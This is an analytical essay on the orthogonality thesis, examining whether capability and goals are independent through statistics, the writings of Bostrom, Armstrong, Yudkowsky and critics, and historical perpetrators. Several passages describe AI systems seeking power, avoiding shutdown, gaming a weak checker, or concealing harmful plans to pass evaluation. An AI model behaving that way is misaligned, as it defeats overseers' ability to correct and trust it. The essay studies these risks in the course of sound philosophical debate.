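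Capability and goals are independent if each goal is equally common at every level of capability, which can be checked without placing goals on a scale. This is a stricter test than the one in the tables. For example, two percent of capable people and two percent of everyone else might have harmful goals, but within those groups the capable might mostly want power and the others revenge. Capability would then be independent of whether someone's goals are harmful, but not of which goals they have.

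Strict independence between capability and all possible goals is almost certainly false. Nobody can want to prove a theorem in number theory without some idea of what it says, so that goal must be more common among people who can understand the theorem. This gives no reassurance about harmful goals, since wanting people dead takes very little understanding. But the question of whether capability and goals are independent is too broad to be useful, and it is better to ask how large the dependence is between capability and a particular kind of goal.

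Any answer also depends on the population, because a probability always refers to some set of agents. Suppose two imaginary countries have 10,000 people each. In the peaceful one, 1,000 people are highly capable, and 1 percent of people at every level of capability have harmful goals. In the violent one, war and emigration have left only 100 highly capable people, and 10 percent of people at every level of capability have harmful goals. Capability and harmful goals are independent within each country.

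Across the two countries combined, 20 of the 1,100 capable people (1.8 percent) have harmful goals, compared with 1,080 of the other 18,900 (5.7 percent). Capable people now seem about a third as likely as others to have harmful goals, although ability makes no difference within either country. A researcher who had only the combined figures might well conclude that intelligence makes harmful goals less likely.

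Selection can also create a correlation between ability and ruthlessness. Suppose one person in ten is able, one in ten is ruthless, and the two traits are independent. Out of every 1,000 people, 90 are only able, 90 are only ruthless and 10 are both. If a dictator promotes everyone who has at least one of the traits, a tenth of the able officials are ruthless, and so are all the officials who are not able. Anyone who studied only the officials would find that able people are much less likely to be ruthless, but the difference would come from how the dictator chose them. If the dictator instead promoted only people with both traits, a historian would find that every official was both able and ruthless, even though the population was the same.

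Geddes's data show how much the choice of population can matter. Labour repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth among the East Asian countries alone, compared with 7 percent across the wider set of developing countries.

A researcher can define the population of people, or of AI systems that companies have trained so far, even if drawing a fair sample is hard. But there is no agreed way to sample at random from "all possible minds". Until somebody specifies one, the claim that capability and goals are independent across all possible minds has no definite meaning, and no evidence could count for or against it.

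## Which claim does the orthogonality thesis make, and which does a case for AI risk need?

Bostrom wrote about *possible* agents, and a probability needs a definite population, so his thesis as worded cannot be a claim about proportions. But people have used its name for claims of very different strength. Here are four, ordered roughly by how much it would take to establish them:

| Claim | In plain words | What would undermine it |
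|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | A capable mind can have harmful goals | A fault shared by every example, including Göring and Seyss-Inquart |
| Armstrong's restricted thesis | Capable agents can exist with almost any final goal | A large class of goals that no capable agent could have |
| Yudkowsky's strong form | A capable agent with a strange goal needs no special flaw or complication | Evidence that strange goals make an agent worse at thinking |
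| Statistical independence | Among actual agents, each goal is equally common at every level of capability | Any difference, in either direction |

Statistical independence neither follows from Armstrong's or Yudkowsky's claim nor implies either of them. If nobody in a country cares only about paperclips, then ability and that goal are independent there, even if no capable mind *could* have that goal. Conversely, almost any goal might be possible for a capable mind even in a country where the ablest people are nearly all kind.

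### Minds that could exist

Bostrom wrote that intelligence and goals can "freely vary". Armstrong does not defend this claim, because it is hard to say what it would mean for an agent to move freely from one combination to another. His restricted thesis is only about which agents could exist. Since it is easy to make a clever agent less intelligent, he only has to show that *highly* intelligent agents could have almost any goal.

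The argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that gets as much reward as possible. AIXI works with any reward, but no real computer could run it. Armstrong therefore imagines asking such an agent to design a machine that could run in our world and would pursue some goal, G. If the agent could succeed, the machine can exist. Anyone who disagrees has to name a goal that no designer could build a machine to pursue, not even a whole society with a million years and huge resources.

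This is persuasive about what can exist. Armstrong admits that the case is weaker for machines that people could actually build. For those, he defends only the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. An opponent might answer that such machines could not have large categories of goals, which Armstrong calls incompleteness. A stronger objection is convergence, the claim that all superintelligent machines end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong finds convergence very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if designers expected it and did everything they could to prevent it. The same argument is less effective against incompleteness.

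Many positions lie between these. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström pictures an AI's goal as something that may shift and then settle. It might be able to settle almost anywhere, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, or only on the one true morality. If the number of goals it could settle on is somewhere in between, the main job of safety researchers would be to find the good ones and start the AI close to one of them.

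Yudkowsky's strong form adds that an agent with a strange goal need not be damaged in any way. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people could easily work out how to make a great many, and they would still eat and look after themselves. A machine that wants paperclips for their own sake only has to do the same thinking without being paid.

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false if wanting paperclips required a blind spot, such as an inability to notice that paperclips are pointless, and that blind spot made the machine a worse planner than someone who was merely paid to make them. Similarly, if nobody could keep a murderous aim without believing propaganda, people with such an aim would have a less accurate view of the world. Even if this was true of Seyss-Inquart, he was evidently still able to govern an occupied country for years.

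Yudkowsky means that the agent itself need not think any harder than its goal requires. Developers might still find it very hard to give a machine that goal with the methods they use. For instance, one version of AIXI that needs only a finite (though enormous) amount of computing power can have only goals about its own inputs, and would be difficult to adapt to the goal of making diamonds. Yudkowsky doesn't see this as an objection, because the claim is only that at least one suitable design exists.

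The AI researcher Nora Belrose thinks the strong form is plainly false. She argues that some goals are much harder than others to instil in an AI because the relevant training data is harder to find. A defender of the thesis replied that how competently an AI pursues a goal is separate from whether it pursues the goal at all. Belrose seems to be right about what is easy to train, and that matters a great deal for risk, but it does not count against a claim about which designs are possible.

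### Versions that depend on surroundings or on ignorance

A second thesis, the one that covers every environment, is also called "strong". Häggström, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that this thesis is false, because an AI that has to deal with powerful rivals may have good reason to rewrite its own goals.

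Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she cooperates. Once she has cooperated, the AI would lose something and gain nothing by rewarding her, so she expects it to cheat and refuses to cooperate. The AI would do better, even by its present goals, if it visibly changed itself to want to keep promises. A more intelligent AI is likely to make different changes of this kind from a less intelligent one, so an AI's final goals come to depend partly on its intelligence.

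An AI that dominates its surroundings has no such reason to change. One that faces a few powerful agents will probably change somewhat. In cut-throat competition among equals, the three expect AIs to converge on nearly the same goals, namely those that help an AI survive among other AIs, which need not include concern for people. All of this is consistent with the claim that each pairing can occur in *some* environment.

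*General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong's 2012 draft, contains a version of the thesis about what people know. Armstrong called it "Bayesian", after the approach that treats probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised with evidence. Armstrong argued that, as far as anyone could tell before people started building AIs, superintelligent ones might have more or less any goal. The range of likely goals was expected to narrow as people learned how AI would work, what tasks it would do and whether designers could give it the goals they wanted. On the eve of the first AIs, the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed". A machine with any goal would still be possible in theory, but the likely outcome would be either the goals its designers wanted or some specific set of errors.

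The published paper leaves this passage out. It seems more important today than when Armstrong wrote it, because companies now build capable AIs by particular methods, and researchers can study what those methods produce.

Someone who doesn't know how capability and goals are related can also give the same estimate as someone who knows they are independent. Suppose 2 percent of all agents have harmful goals. One researcher has measured the share among capable agents, and it is also 2 percent. Another has no data and thinks the share among capable agents is equally likely to be 0.2 percent or 3.8 percent. Both will put the chance that a particular capable agent has harmful goals at 2 percent. But the second researcher is sure that capability and goals are not independent, and checking a few hundred capable agents would probably show which figure is right.

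### The charge of equivocation

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Sasha Cooper accuses many people who worry about AI of switching between these claims. Cooper calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which a debater makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one that sounds similar when somebody objects, and later goes back to the bold one.

The safe claim is that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. Cooper describes two bolder claims: that there is a substantial chance of AI being unfriendly, and that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. Cooper finds the first plausible and the second much harder to defend. The complaint is that arguments showing only that an intelligent AI could have almost any goal support neither of the bolder claims.

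Cooper blames some of the confusion on Bostrom's and Armstrong's wording, but doesn't think either meant to mislead anyone. "Extremely little constraint", for example, could mean that few combinations are impossible, or that almost every goal is about equally likely. Cooper also points out that Armstrong argues against an extreme opponent, who thinks all superintelligent machines *must* share a small set of goals. A strong but imperfect tendency towards decent goals would fit everything Armstrong says.

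Bostrom uses the phrase "the independence of intelligence and final goals" while explaining how people might predict what a superintelligent machine will want. One way is to find out who will build it, what goals they intend it to have and whether they are competent enough to give it those goals. If careful developers built all the most capable machines, capability and goals would be strongly dependent, but Bostrom's thesis would still be true.

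To see how common the confusion was, Cooper posted two polls. In one, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Somebody then pointed out that these respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other. In the other poll, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 people chose answers about theoretical possibility. But an early comment under that poll had called the absence of any statistical relationship clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing that answer.

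The polls are far too small to measure how many people are confused, and the majority answer seems to have changed with the wording. Cooper admits that the sample was tiny and guesses that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists who know the thesis take it to mean independence, a range that is sensibly wide given the evidence. (Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and many of them work on AI risk.)

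Cooper also quotes published examples, which are better evidence that some people make the mistake. The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario associated with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, wrote that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Cooper could not remember whether Bostrom had claimed this or MacAskill had read it into his book.

Some readers doubted that many people base their worry on orthogonality alone, since well-known writers on AI risk give other reasons. In his message to Caplan, for example, Yudkowsky argues that AI is not automatically nice, that agents with many different goals would find it useful to gain resources, and that AI might become more capable very quickly. He concludes that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. A critic objected that all this is compatible with alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers want) being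 easy. But Yudkowsky said immediately after the list that there were further reasons to expect difficulty, so quoting only the list makes his argument look weaker than it was.

Critics of the thesis can also switch between claims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes it as a claim about what an intelligent agent could pursue "in theory", but then calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The story may well be unrealistic, but that is a judgment about probability. A paperclip-maximizing machine can be possible in theory even if intelligence and decent values nearly always develop together.

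### Did Bostrom move from possibility to probability?

Belrose makes a similar charge against Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. She reads two of its chapters as arguing that because an AI *could* have terrible goals, it probably will. She says there would be little reason to bring up a thesis as weak as orthogonality without that fallacy. She thinks the thesis is false if it is about how probable different combinations of intelligence and goals are. Scott Aaronson similarly rejects what he calls the "practical" version.

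The essay *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* defends the thesis by pointing out that people used to believe the opposite. That is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, because an obvious truth is worth stating if enough people deny it. But it is no evidence that harmful goals are likely.

Belrose's description does not quite fit the passage in dispute. Bostrom says that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is no less possible than one that values human welfare. He adds that the pi calculator would be "technically a lot easier" to build, and infers that, without special effort, the first superintelligence *may* have some such goal. A reader who pointed this out to Belrose disagreed with Bostrom that a superintelligence with a simple goal would be easier to build, but thought he had given a separate argument. The reader also said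 Bostrom was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because he should have warned explicitly against the fallacy.

Bostrom's case for AI risk depends on his second premise. That premise is natural if programmers have to write an AI's goal in code, since "calculate digits of pi" is easy to write and "care about people" is not. It is much less natural for a system that learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

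Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues this point using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A superintelligent AI, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad proposed this to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a modern AI need not take a badly worded instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about the AI's goals, because an agent can know what people object to without caring, as the men at Wannsee did. The actual behaviour of trained models is better evidence than their answers about an imaginary case.

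### The missing premise

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard case for AI risk to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon object that the premises use "intelligence" in two senses. Even if they are wrong, the premises imply only that an uncontrollable AI with terrible goals *could* exist, not that one is likely.

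The gap is easy to see if we write the chance of disaster as three factors multiplied together:

P(disaster) = P(uncontrolled superintelligence) × P(harmful goals | uncontrolled superintelligence) × P(disaster | both)

This counts only disasters that happen in this way. Suppose, for illustration, that the first and last factors are each 50 percent. The chance of disaster is then 10 percent if the chance of harmful goals is 40 percent, and one in 4,000 if the chance of harmful goals is one in a thousand. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both. It removes one reason for setting the chance of harmful goals at zero, the belief that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it does not provide an estimate of that chance.

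Häggström defends the argument by taking "risk" to mean any probability above zero. Some philosophers think that there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and obey. Häggström doubts this but thinks it might be true, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe, though not to zero. Reading "risk" this way makes the conclusion defensible but very weak. He recognizes this and says in a footnote that he does not mean a tiny probability. His own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10 percent. The two premises could not have produced that figure, and he defends it in a separate book.

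Other writers state the missing premise explicitly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists orthogonality as one of several obstacles to a good outcome. Two others are that people do not know their own values exactly, which makes it hard to specify what an AI should pursue, and that an AI may come out of training with different goals from the ones its developers specified. The page *Instrumental Convergence* in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that a superintelligence could *in principle* pursue any final goal, and then that *in practice* current methods can produce a huge variety of final goals which researchers find hard to predict or shape. The case for risk depends on the second claim, which only evidence about those methods can support.

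Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the orthogonality thesis as one limited premise in an argument about AI risk. Power is useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents may tend to seek it unless something stops them. The orthogonality thesis implies that high intelligence alone does not guarantee goals that would stop them. A separate premise is that alignment is difficult, or at least that it is hard to be sure of success before releasing the AI. Tarsney concludes only that developers shouldn't be *extremely* confident that a new AI won't seek power, and he is unsure whether alignment will turn out to be hard.

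Thorstad thinks that even this kind of argument leaves out too much. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AI is likely to disempower humanity, one has to show that AIs would want power enough, and care little enough about the consequences, to do so. Many people want money and rank, as Göring did, but very few would do what he did to get them.

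An AI's goals can also be slightly wrong without being dangerous. Thorstad's example is an AI that puts a little too much value on people drinking green tea. So evidence that training often produces imperfect goals is not enough to show that it often produces catastrophic ones.

### Can we get the probability by counting goals?

Yudkowsky notes that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so that many chances for a statement like "some mind wants paperclips" to be true. This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, but it supports the statement "some mind is kind" equally well, and it doesn't show which of these minds anyone will build.

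People who go further sometimes imagine that developers pick an AI's goals at random from this vast range. If they did, and hardly any of the possible goals were compatible with human survival, disaster would be almost certain. Cooper suggests that people reach this conclusion by combining the size of the range with the belief that intelligence and goals are independent.

But independence contributes very little here, because it means only that capable AIs are as likely as other AIs to have harmful goals. If one weak AI in a thousand has harmful goals, then under independence so does one powerful AI in a thousand, which would be good news. The alarming conclusion comes from assuming that goals are drawn at random. Developers do not choose goals at random, though they may fail to get the goals they aim for.

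The result of counting also depends on how one describes the possibilities. Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a simplified kind of agent that moves between states, some of which it values more than others. They proved that under most ways of assigning these values to the states, the agent does better by keeping its options open than by entering a single state it can never leave. Being switched off is usually such a state, so most of these agents would avoid it.

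Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and never leaves. If Dreamland is large enough, the agent would prefer to go there under most shufflings. By the same reasoning, developers could make most AIs safe just by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is because a sensible agent would see that these states are much the same and wouldn't care how many there are. In that case, the number of options is also a poor guide to whether an agent would resist being switched off.

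### How high does the probability have to be?

It depends on what one proposes to do about it. A precaution is worth taking if

(chance of disaster) × (share of that chance it removes) × (size of the loss) > cost of the precaution

Suppose a disaster would cost the equivalent of $10 trillion, and a precaution would halve the chance of it. A $1 billion research programme that did this would be worth funding if the chance of disaster were more than 0.02 percent. A long delay that cost $1 trillion would be worth it only if the chance were more than 20 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent should support the research and oppose the delay. So two people who agree about every probability can still disagree about whether there is "a case for AI risk" if they have different precautions in mind.

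Most people would consider human extinction much worse than the $10 trillion loss in this example. A larger loss lowers both thresholds. If the loss is large enough, even a minute probability seems to justify enormous sacrifices, much as Pascal argued that even a small chance of heaven is worth a lifetime of piety. Many people distrust this kind of reasoning, and Häggström says explicitly that he is not using it. Müller and Cannon make a weaker claim, that the stakes make AI risk worth investigating even if the probability is very small. This is easier to accept because investigation takes few resources.

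Nowhere does this calculation require capability and goals to be independent. Imagine that developers release ten separately trained AIs, each so powerful that it would cause a disaster if it had harmful goals. Here is the chance of at least one disaster, using the percentages from the three imaginary worlds:

| | Chance that each AI has harmful goals | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
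| Gentle world | 0.2% | 2% |
| Independent world | 2% | 18% |
| Harsh world | 4% | 34% |

In the gentle world, capable agents are ten times less likely than average to have harmful goals, but the chance of disaster is still one in fifty. Few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. In the harsh world, capable agents are more likely than average to have harmful goals, so the danger is greater than it would be if capability and goals were independent.

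These figures assume that the ten AIs' goals are unrelated. If developers train them all in much the same way, they may all turn out well or all go wrong, and in the extreme case the chance of disaster is no higher for ten than for one. The same goes for a million copies of a single AI, which would all start out with the same goals.

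## How have defenders of the thesis used perpetrators?

In the 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong claims that people could build an AI with any goal that a human being has ever had, however "pathological, bizarre or extreme" it may be. He adds in a footnote that a goal almost unknown among people could become common among machines, because developers can copy an AI.

### From one murderer to one machine

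Göring is an existence proof that a human mind can have his goals. To extend the argument to machines, Armstrong also needs the premise that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build one with a goal similar to any goal a human has.

The premise is most convincing for a brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's mind, because an accurate copy of Göring would want what Göring wanted. Nobody can make one yet. For other kinds of AI, Armstrong points out that evolution has already produced minds with human goals, and that designers are likely to imitate the human mind. He adds that human goals are the easiest for people to understand, and so the easiest to try to build in. Understanding a goal doesn't make it easy to instil, but the claim is only that developers *could* do it, and it is hard to see why a determined team would never manage to build a machine as greedy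 as Göring.

The argument works equally well for good goals, since Armstrong's examples of human variety include religious saints and firefighters as well as serial killers.

The argument from perpetrators also needs extending to cover goals like making paperclips, since perpetrators mostly wanted familiar things like power and money. Armstrong suggests starting with a human goal and modifying it into a less human one. Developers might reward a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour, or edit its goals directly. They could take a charity worker obsessed with saving lives but with no wish to meet the people saved, and replace "saving lives" with "making paperclips". Armstrong admits that this is more speculative. A critic who thinks intelligence grows out of an organism's needs would doubt that the worker's skill could survive the change.

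### Murder as a job

Armstrong uses the example of an official who organises a genocide for his salary. But this official is an awkward case for the existence proof, because the killing is not what he ultimately wants.

He starts with the example of someone who has a gun to their head. Their final goal is to avoid being shot, so they will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, whether filling in papers or bombing a village. The threat does not change how intelligent they are. People therefore take on a far wider range of instrumental goals than final goals.

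Armstrong then imagines a single AI with two parts that play the gunman and the captive. The gunman part checks whether a goal is being met and punishes the captive part if it isn't. The gunman part can be quite stupid, but the captive part needs human-level ability and a strong wish to survive. The whole machine then pursues the gunman's goal with the captive's intelligence. A bureaucracy works in a similar way, with money in place of the gun, and Armstrong mentions people who organise the logistics of genocides in this context.

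Defenders can answer the objection from careerism by pointing to the state rather than its officials. Even if some of the men at Wannsee cared only about promotion, the state that employed them pursued mass murder very capably. This example doesn't show that great capability and a murderous goal occur together in one human mind, but it does suggest how a designer could combine them in a machine, since a machine can have parts just as an office has staff.

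The weak point is the stupid checker, because a clever subordinate can often fool a dim supervisor. An employee paid by the number of forms he completes, for example, may complete many useless ones. If the working part of the AI learns to do the same, the machine will pursue whatever satisfies the checker. Armstrong limits the claim to goals that the "corporation" can measure, but the measurement probably also has to be hard to fake.

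He adds that a humanlike worker would soon adopt the employer's goals, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. The gunman would then be unnecessary. Something like this may have happened to officials who joined the Nazi party for their careers in 1933 and had served it for nine years by the time of the conference.

### Thirteen scientists

The published version of *General purpose intelligence* opens with a passage that the draft lacks. Scientists and mathematicians are the stereotype of high intelligence, Armstrong writes, but their ethics "have been all over the map". He names thirteen:

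| Armstrong's description | Scientists |
|---|---|
| Left-wing | Oppenheimer |
| Right-wing | von Neumann |
| Other political groupings of their time | Galois, Lavoisier |
| Very humanitarian | Darwin, Einstein (outside his private life) |
| Amoral | von Braun |
| Commercially belligerent | Edison |
| Vindictive | Newton |
| Genuinely evil | Teichmüller, Lenard, Kaczynski, Ishii |

Ishii is the best example of the four in the last row, because only he ran an atrocity on a large scale. Oswald Teichmüller was a brilliant German mathematician and a committed Nazi. In 1933, as a student at Göttingen, he led a boycott of the lectures of Edmund Landau, a Jewish professor. Philipp Lenard, who won the Nobel Prize in physics, campaigned against what he called Jewish physics. Both men used their standing to persecute colleagues, but neither is known for organising killings. Ted Kaczynski, a former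 mathematics professor, killed three people with home-made bombs.

Teichmüller is a weaker case than Göring in two ways. Driving a professor out of a lecture hall is a much smaller crime than setting up concentration camps, and proving theorems shows less of the general skill at planning that Bostrom means by intelligence. But there is less doubt about Teichmüller's motives than about a careerist's, because he seems to have acted from conviction.

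Armstrong cautiously concludes that the examples "hint" that high intelligence does not strongly affect scientists' ethics, and that the two seem to vary independently "to some extent". But Armstrong chose the thirteen names for their variety, so they cannot show how strongly intelligence affects ethics. A list of postmen chosen the same way would surely also include people with very different politics and morals.

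The list does show that high intelligence, at the human level, does not make everyone's ethics the same. That is evidence against convergence among people, although some of the entries are not very relevant. People can vote for different parties, or be nasty to their rivals, and still have the same final goals.

Opponents of the thesis can choose examples from the same group. Dung describes opponents who expect a superintelligence to recognise that killing everyone is wrong, just as Einstein and his fellow physicists recognised that Nazism was immoral. Einstein is also on Armstrong's list, at one end of the range.

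Armstrong acknowledges in another footnote that fame distorts such lists. He says that societies generally decide who may become prominent, so biographies of famous people understate the range of human motives. He is right about the range, because this selection can only leave kinds of people out. But his point doesn't help us estimate how common each motive is, because some societies keep ruthless people from becoming prominent and others promote them.

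### Who had the chance?

Armstrong also remarks that few scientists have ever been in a position to show genuinely evil behaviour. That matters, because the small number of known cases might otherwise look like evidence that scientists are good. We can write the share of scientists who do something evil as

P(evil act) = P(opportunity) × P(evil act | opportunity)

Suppose four out of 10,000 scientists have done something evil. The share who did evil when they had the chance is 0.04 percent if all 10,000 had it, but 20 percent if only twenty did. Naming the four doesn't show which rate is right, and nobody seems to have counted how many scientists had the chance.

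Such a count would be difficult, because people partly make their own opportunities. Ishii lobbied the Japanese army for a biological-warfare programme before he ran one. Kaczynski needed only a cabin and some tools, which thousands of other scientists could have had. So the remark is persuasive about crimes that need a laboratory and prisoners, but much less so about ordinary murder, which scientists could commit as easily as anyone else. If few scientists commit murder, that is some evidence about what they want, or at least about how much they fear prison.

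### A more capable Hitler

The physicist Max Tegmark used Hitler to explain Bostrom's thesis on the podcast *Theories of Everything*, according to Video Highlight's summary of the episode, *Max Tegmark Says Physics Just Swallowed AI*. Tegmark defines intelligence much as Bostrom does, so a more intelligent Hitler with the same goals would have been better at achieving them, and the world would have been worse.

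This example is about adding capability to an agent whose goals stay fixed. It doesn't depend on how often capable people have harmful goals. Adding capability can make an agent more dangerous even if capable agents are usually kinder. In the imaginary gentle world, 0.2 percent of capable people had harmful goals, compared with about 2 percent of everyone else. If a capable person with harmful goals does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary person with harmful goals, the average damage per person is still about ten times as high among the capable.

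But the Hitler example assumes that his goals would have stayed fixed. It doesn't refute someone who thinks that intelligence improves people, and that a far more intelligent Hitler would have seen through his own propaganda and stopped being a Nazi. Extra ability also doesn't always make a harmful person do more harm. A more talented careerist might have found a better job elsewhere.

Armstrong has an argument that would keep the goals fixed while intelligence increases. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the likely results of different actions. Someone could attach it to a human-level AI with any goal. That AI would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. If the human-level AI had Göring's goals, the combined system would be a superintelligence with those goals.

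The historical evidence includes no perpetrator of more than human intelligence, and the Oracle argument helps fill that gap. An opponent of the argument has to say either that nobody could build an accurate Oracle or that using one would change the user's goals. People do sometimes change their minds when they get good answers, but the second reply would have to be true of every possible user, including one whose designers had tried to prevent such a change.

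Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a different argument about added capability. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he says that most individual bad actors are disturbed people, and that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI that makes mass killing easier. He would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over a few years and millions of people. For example, if each of ten million people has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack, at least one of them almost certainly will.

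Amodei is writing about what people might do with AI, and his argument doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis. It is most worrying if ability and murderous intent rarely occur together in people. The rarity of people with both would then be part of what has kept everyone safe, and AI could give murderous people the ability they lack without changing anyone's goals.

### Psychopaths

Defenders of the thesis also mention psychopaths, who may understand what others think is right and wrong but lack the usual concern for it. A psychopath can know that he is hurting someone innocent and not mind. This separates knowing from caring more clearly than the historical cases do, since a Nazi official might have believed that he was saving his country.

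Many psychopaths never take part in an atrocity, so they are better evidence of missing concern than of a wish to do harm.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay by a believer in objective moral truth, gives several replies to the example. The first is that even smart psychopaths care about their own suffering. If intelligence makes a mind care at least about its own welfare, the essay says, the outcome would not be a disaster. But most people would consider it a disaster if a machine killed everyone, even if the machine was happy.

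The other replies are better. Caring about strangers may require following a difficult philosophical argument and then acting on it, and most humans are too weak-willed to do what they know they should. A fully rational AI would not have that weakness. Clever people also disagree about the nature of consciousness, yet a superintelligence might settle the question. The essay argues that, in the same way, the indifference of some clever people to others does not show that a vastly more intelligent mind would be indifferent too.

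That is a fair point about the limits of human examples. But if clever psychopaths are too unintelligent to count as evidence against the opponents' view, kind geniuses can't count as evidence for it either. The essay concludes that the orthogonality thesis has close to a 50 percent chance of being true, and it still treats AI risk as a serious concern.

Tegmark makes a related complaint that AI companies change what a system does by rewarding and punishing it, then describe this as giving it good goals. The chapter list for his podcast episode calls the question of what an AI really wants "The Serial Killer Problem". A murderer who has learned never to mention his plans may pass every interview and still be just as dangerous.

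### Is a murderer the wrong picture?

Some people who worry about AI dislike all these comparisons. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, insists that no serious expert fears an "evil" superintelligence, and notes that Tegmark himself lists this fear among the top myths about AI. The essay compares people with ants. Builders who put up a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because the builders are far more powerful and want something else. Nate Soares likewise said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

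The worry about AI is easy to dismiss if it is pictured as a fear of evil machines. Torres was answering Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had argued that programmers would have no reason to give a computer traits like vengefulness. Shermer quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that people who imagine AI taking over are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker also says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis, but he uses it to argue against the fear of AI. He reasons that if the desire to conquer is not part of intelligence, we need not expect it in a clever machine.

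Hitler is a poor example to offer someone who thinks the worry is about machines with a dictator's ambitions. He did want to conquer, so he seems to confirm that view. Torres's example of builders and ants is a better answer, because builders can wipe out ants without wanting to dominate them.

None of this weakens the existence proof, which only had to show that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Tegmark can use Hitler to make that point and still call evil AI a myth without contradicting himself. The choice of perpetrator also matters, because Göring, who wanted money and rank and didn't care who was in his way, resembles the builders more than a sadist would. Yet even Göring knew that his victims were people, and he lived among others who cared about them. A machine might have no such connection to us, just as the builders have none to ants.

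### Do people expect clever machines to be good?

An existence proof is useful only if somebody believes the claim it refutes. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, to test whether ordinary people believe that claim.

In one study, people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, whose intelligence experts had rated as extremely high or very low. People who read the high-intelligence version expected Tom or OmegaAI to be more moral. In another study, a pill made Tom superhumanly intelligent, or a breakthrough in machine learning did the same for OmegaAI. Ratings of Tom's morality rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of OmegaAI's rose by about 0.9 points more than Tom's.

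These participants might have meant only that a clever machine would *understand* morality better. So in three further studies the researchers gave participants a definition of intelligence close to Bostrom's and asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing why people call something wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm. Participants expected greater intelligence to increase both, but to increase competence more.

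In the last study, participants directly rated the effects of the jump in intelligence on a slider from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). On average, they expected moral motivation to increase in both the man and the machine. If the answers followed a bell curve, the reported effect sizes imply that about four in five participants expected some increase.

This is good evidence that many people connect intelligence with goodness, at least among the British adults who took part online. Some of it may be a halo effect, in which one attractive trait makes people assume others, since people who read that someone was highly moral also rated them as more intelligent. But a halo effect is a less natural explanation of the last study, in which participants answered explicit questions about cause and effect.

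In the last study, participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These answers are compatible if they thought a more intelligent AI would probably mean well but could do far more damage if it didn't.

Myers and Everett warn that people may trust AI for the wrong reason. They accept that more capable current models tend to agree better with human moral judgments, but attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. They also say that the thesis is not a claim of statistical independence. But a few paragraphs later they write that an AI's intelligence "should provide no diagnostic information about that agent's goals". This is a claim of statistical independence, and it does not follow from the thesis they had just described.

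The slip matters for how one should answer the participants. They said they would expect a more intelligent agent to be better motivated, and nobody asked them whether *every* intelligent agent is good. Their belief is about what is likely, so someone can reasonably keep it after learning all about Göring.

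## Does the record of scientists under Nazism count against independence?

Scott Aaronson has defended a more careful version of the belief that intelligent agents usually mean well. In his March 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he argued that ability and good goals tend to go together, and offered the scientists of the Nazi era as evidence.

Aaronson accepts that high intelligence can coexist with terrible goals, which is what a single perpetrator can prove. He writes that a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips is possible, just as there are people with an IQ of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate ability and goals that far. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis only in what he calls its "practically-relevant version". When Yudkowsky objected in the comments,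 Aaronson explained that he was talking about the kinds of minds people are likely to design.

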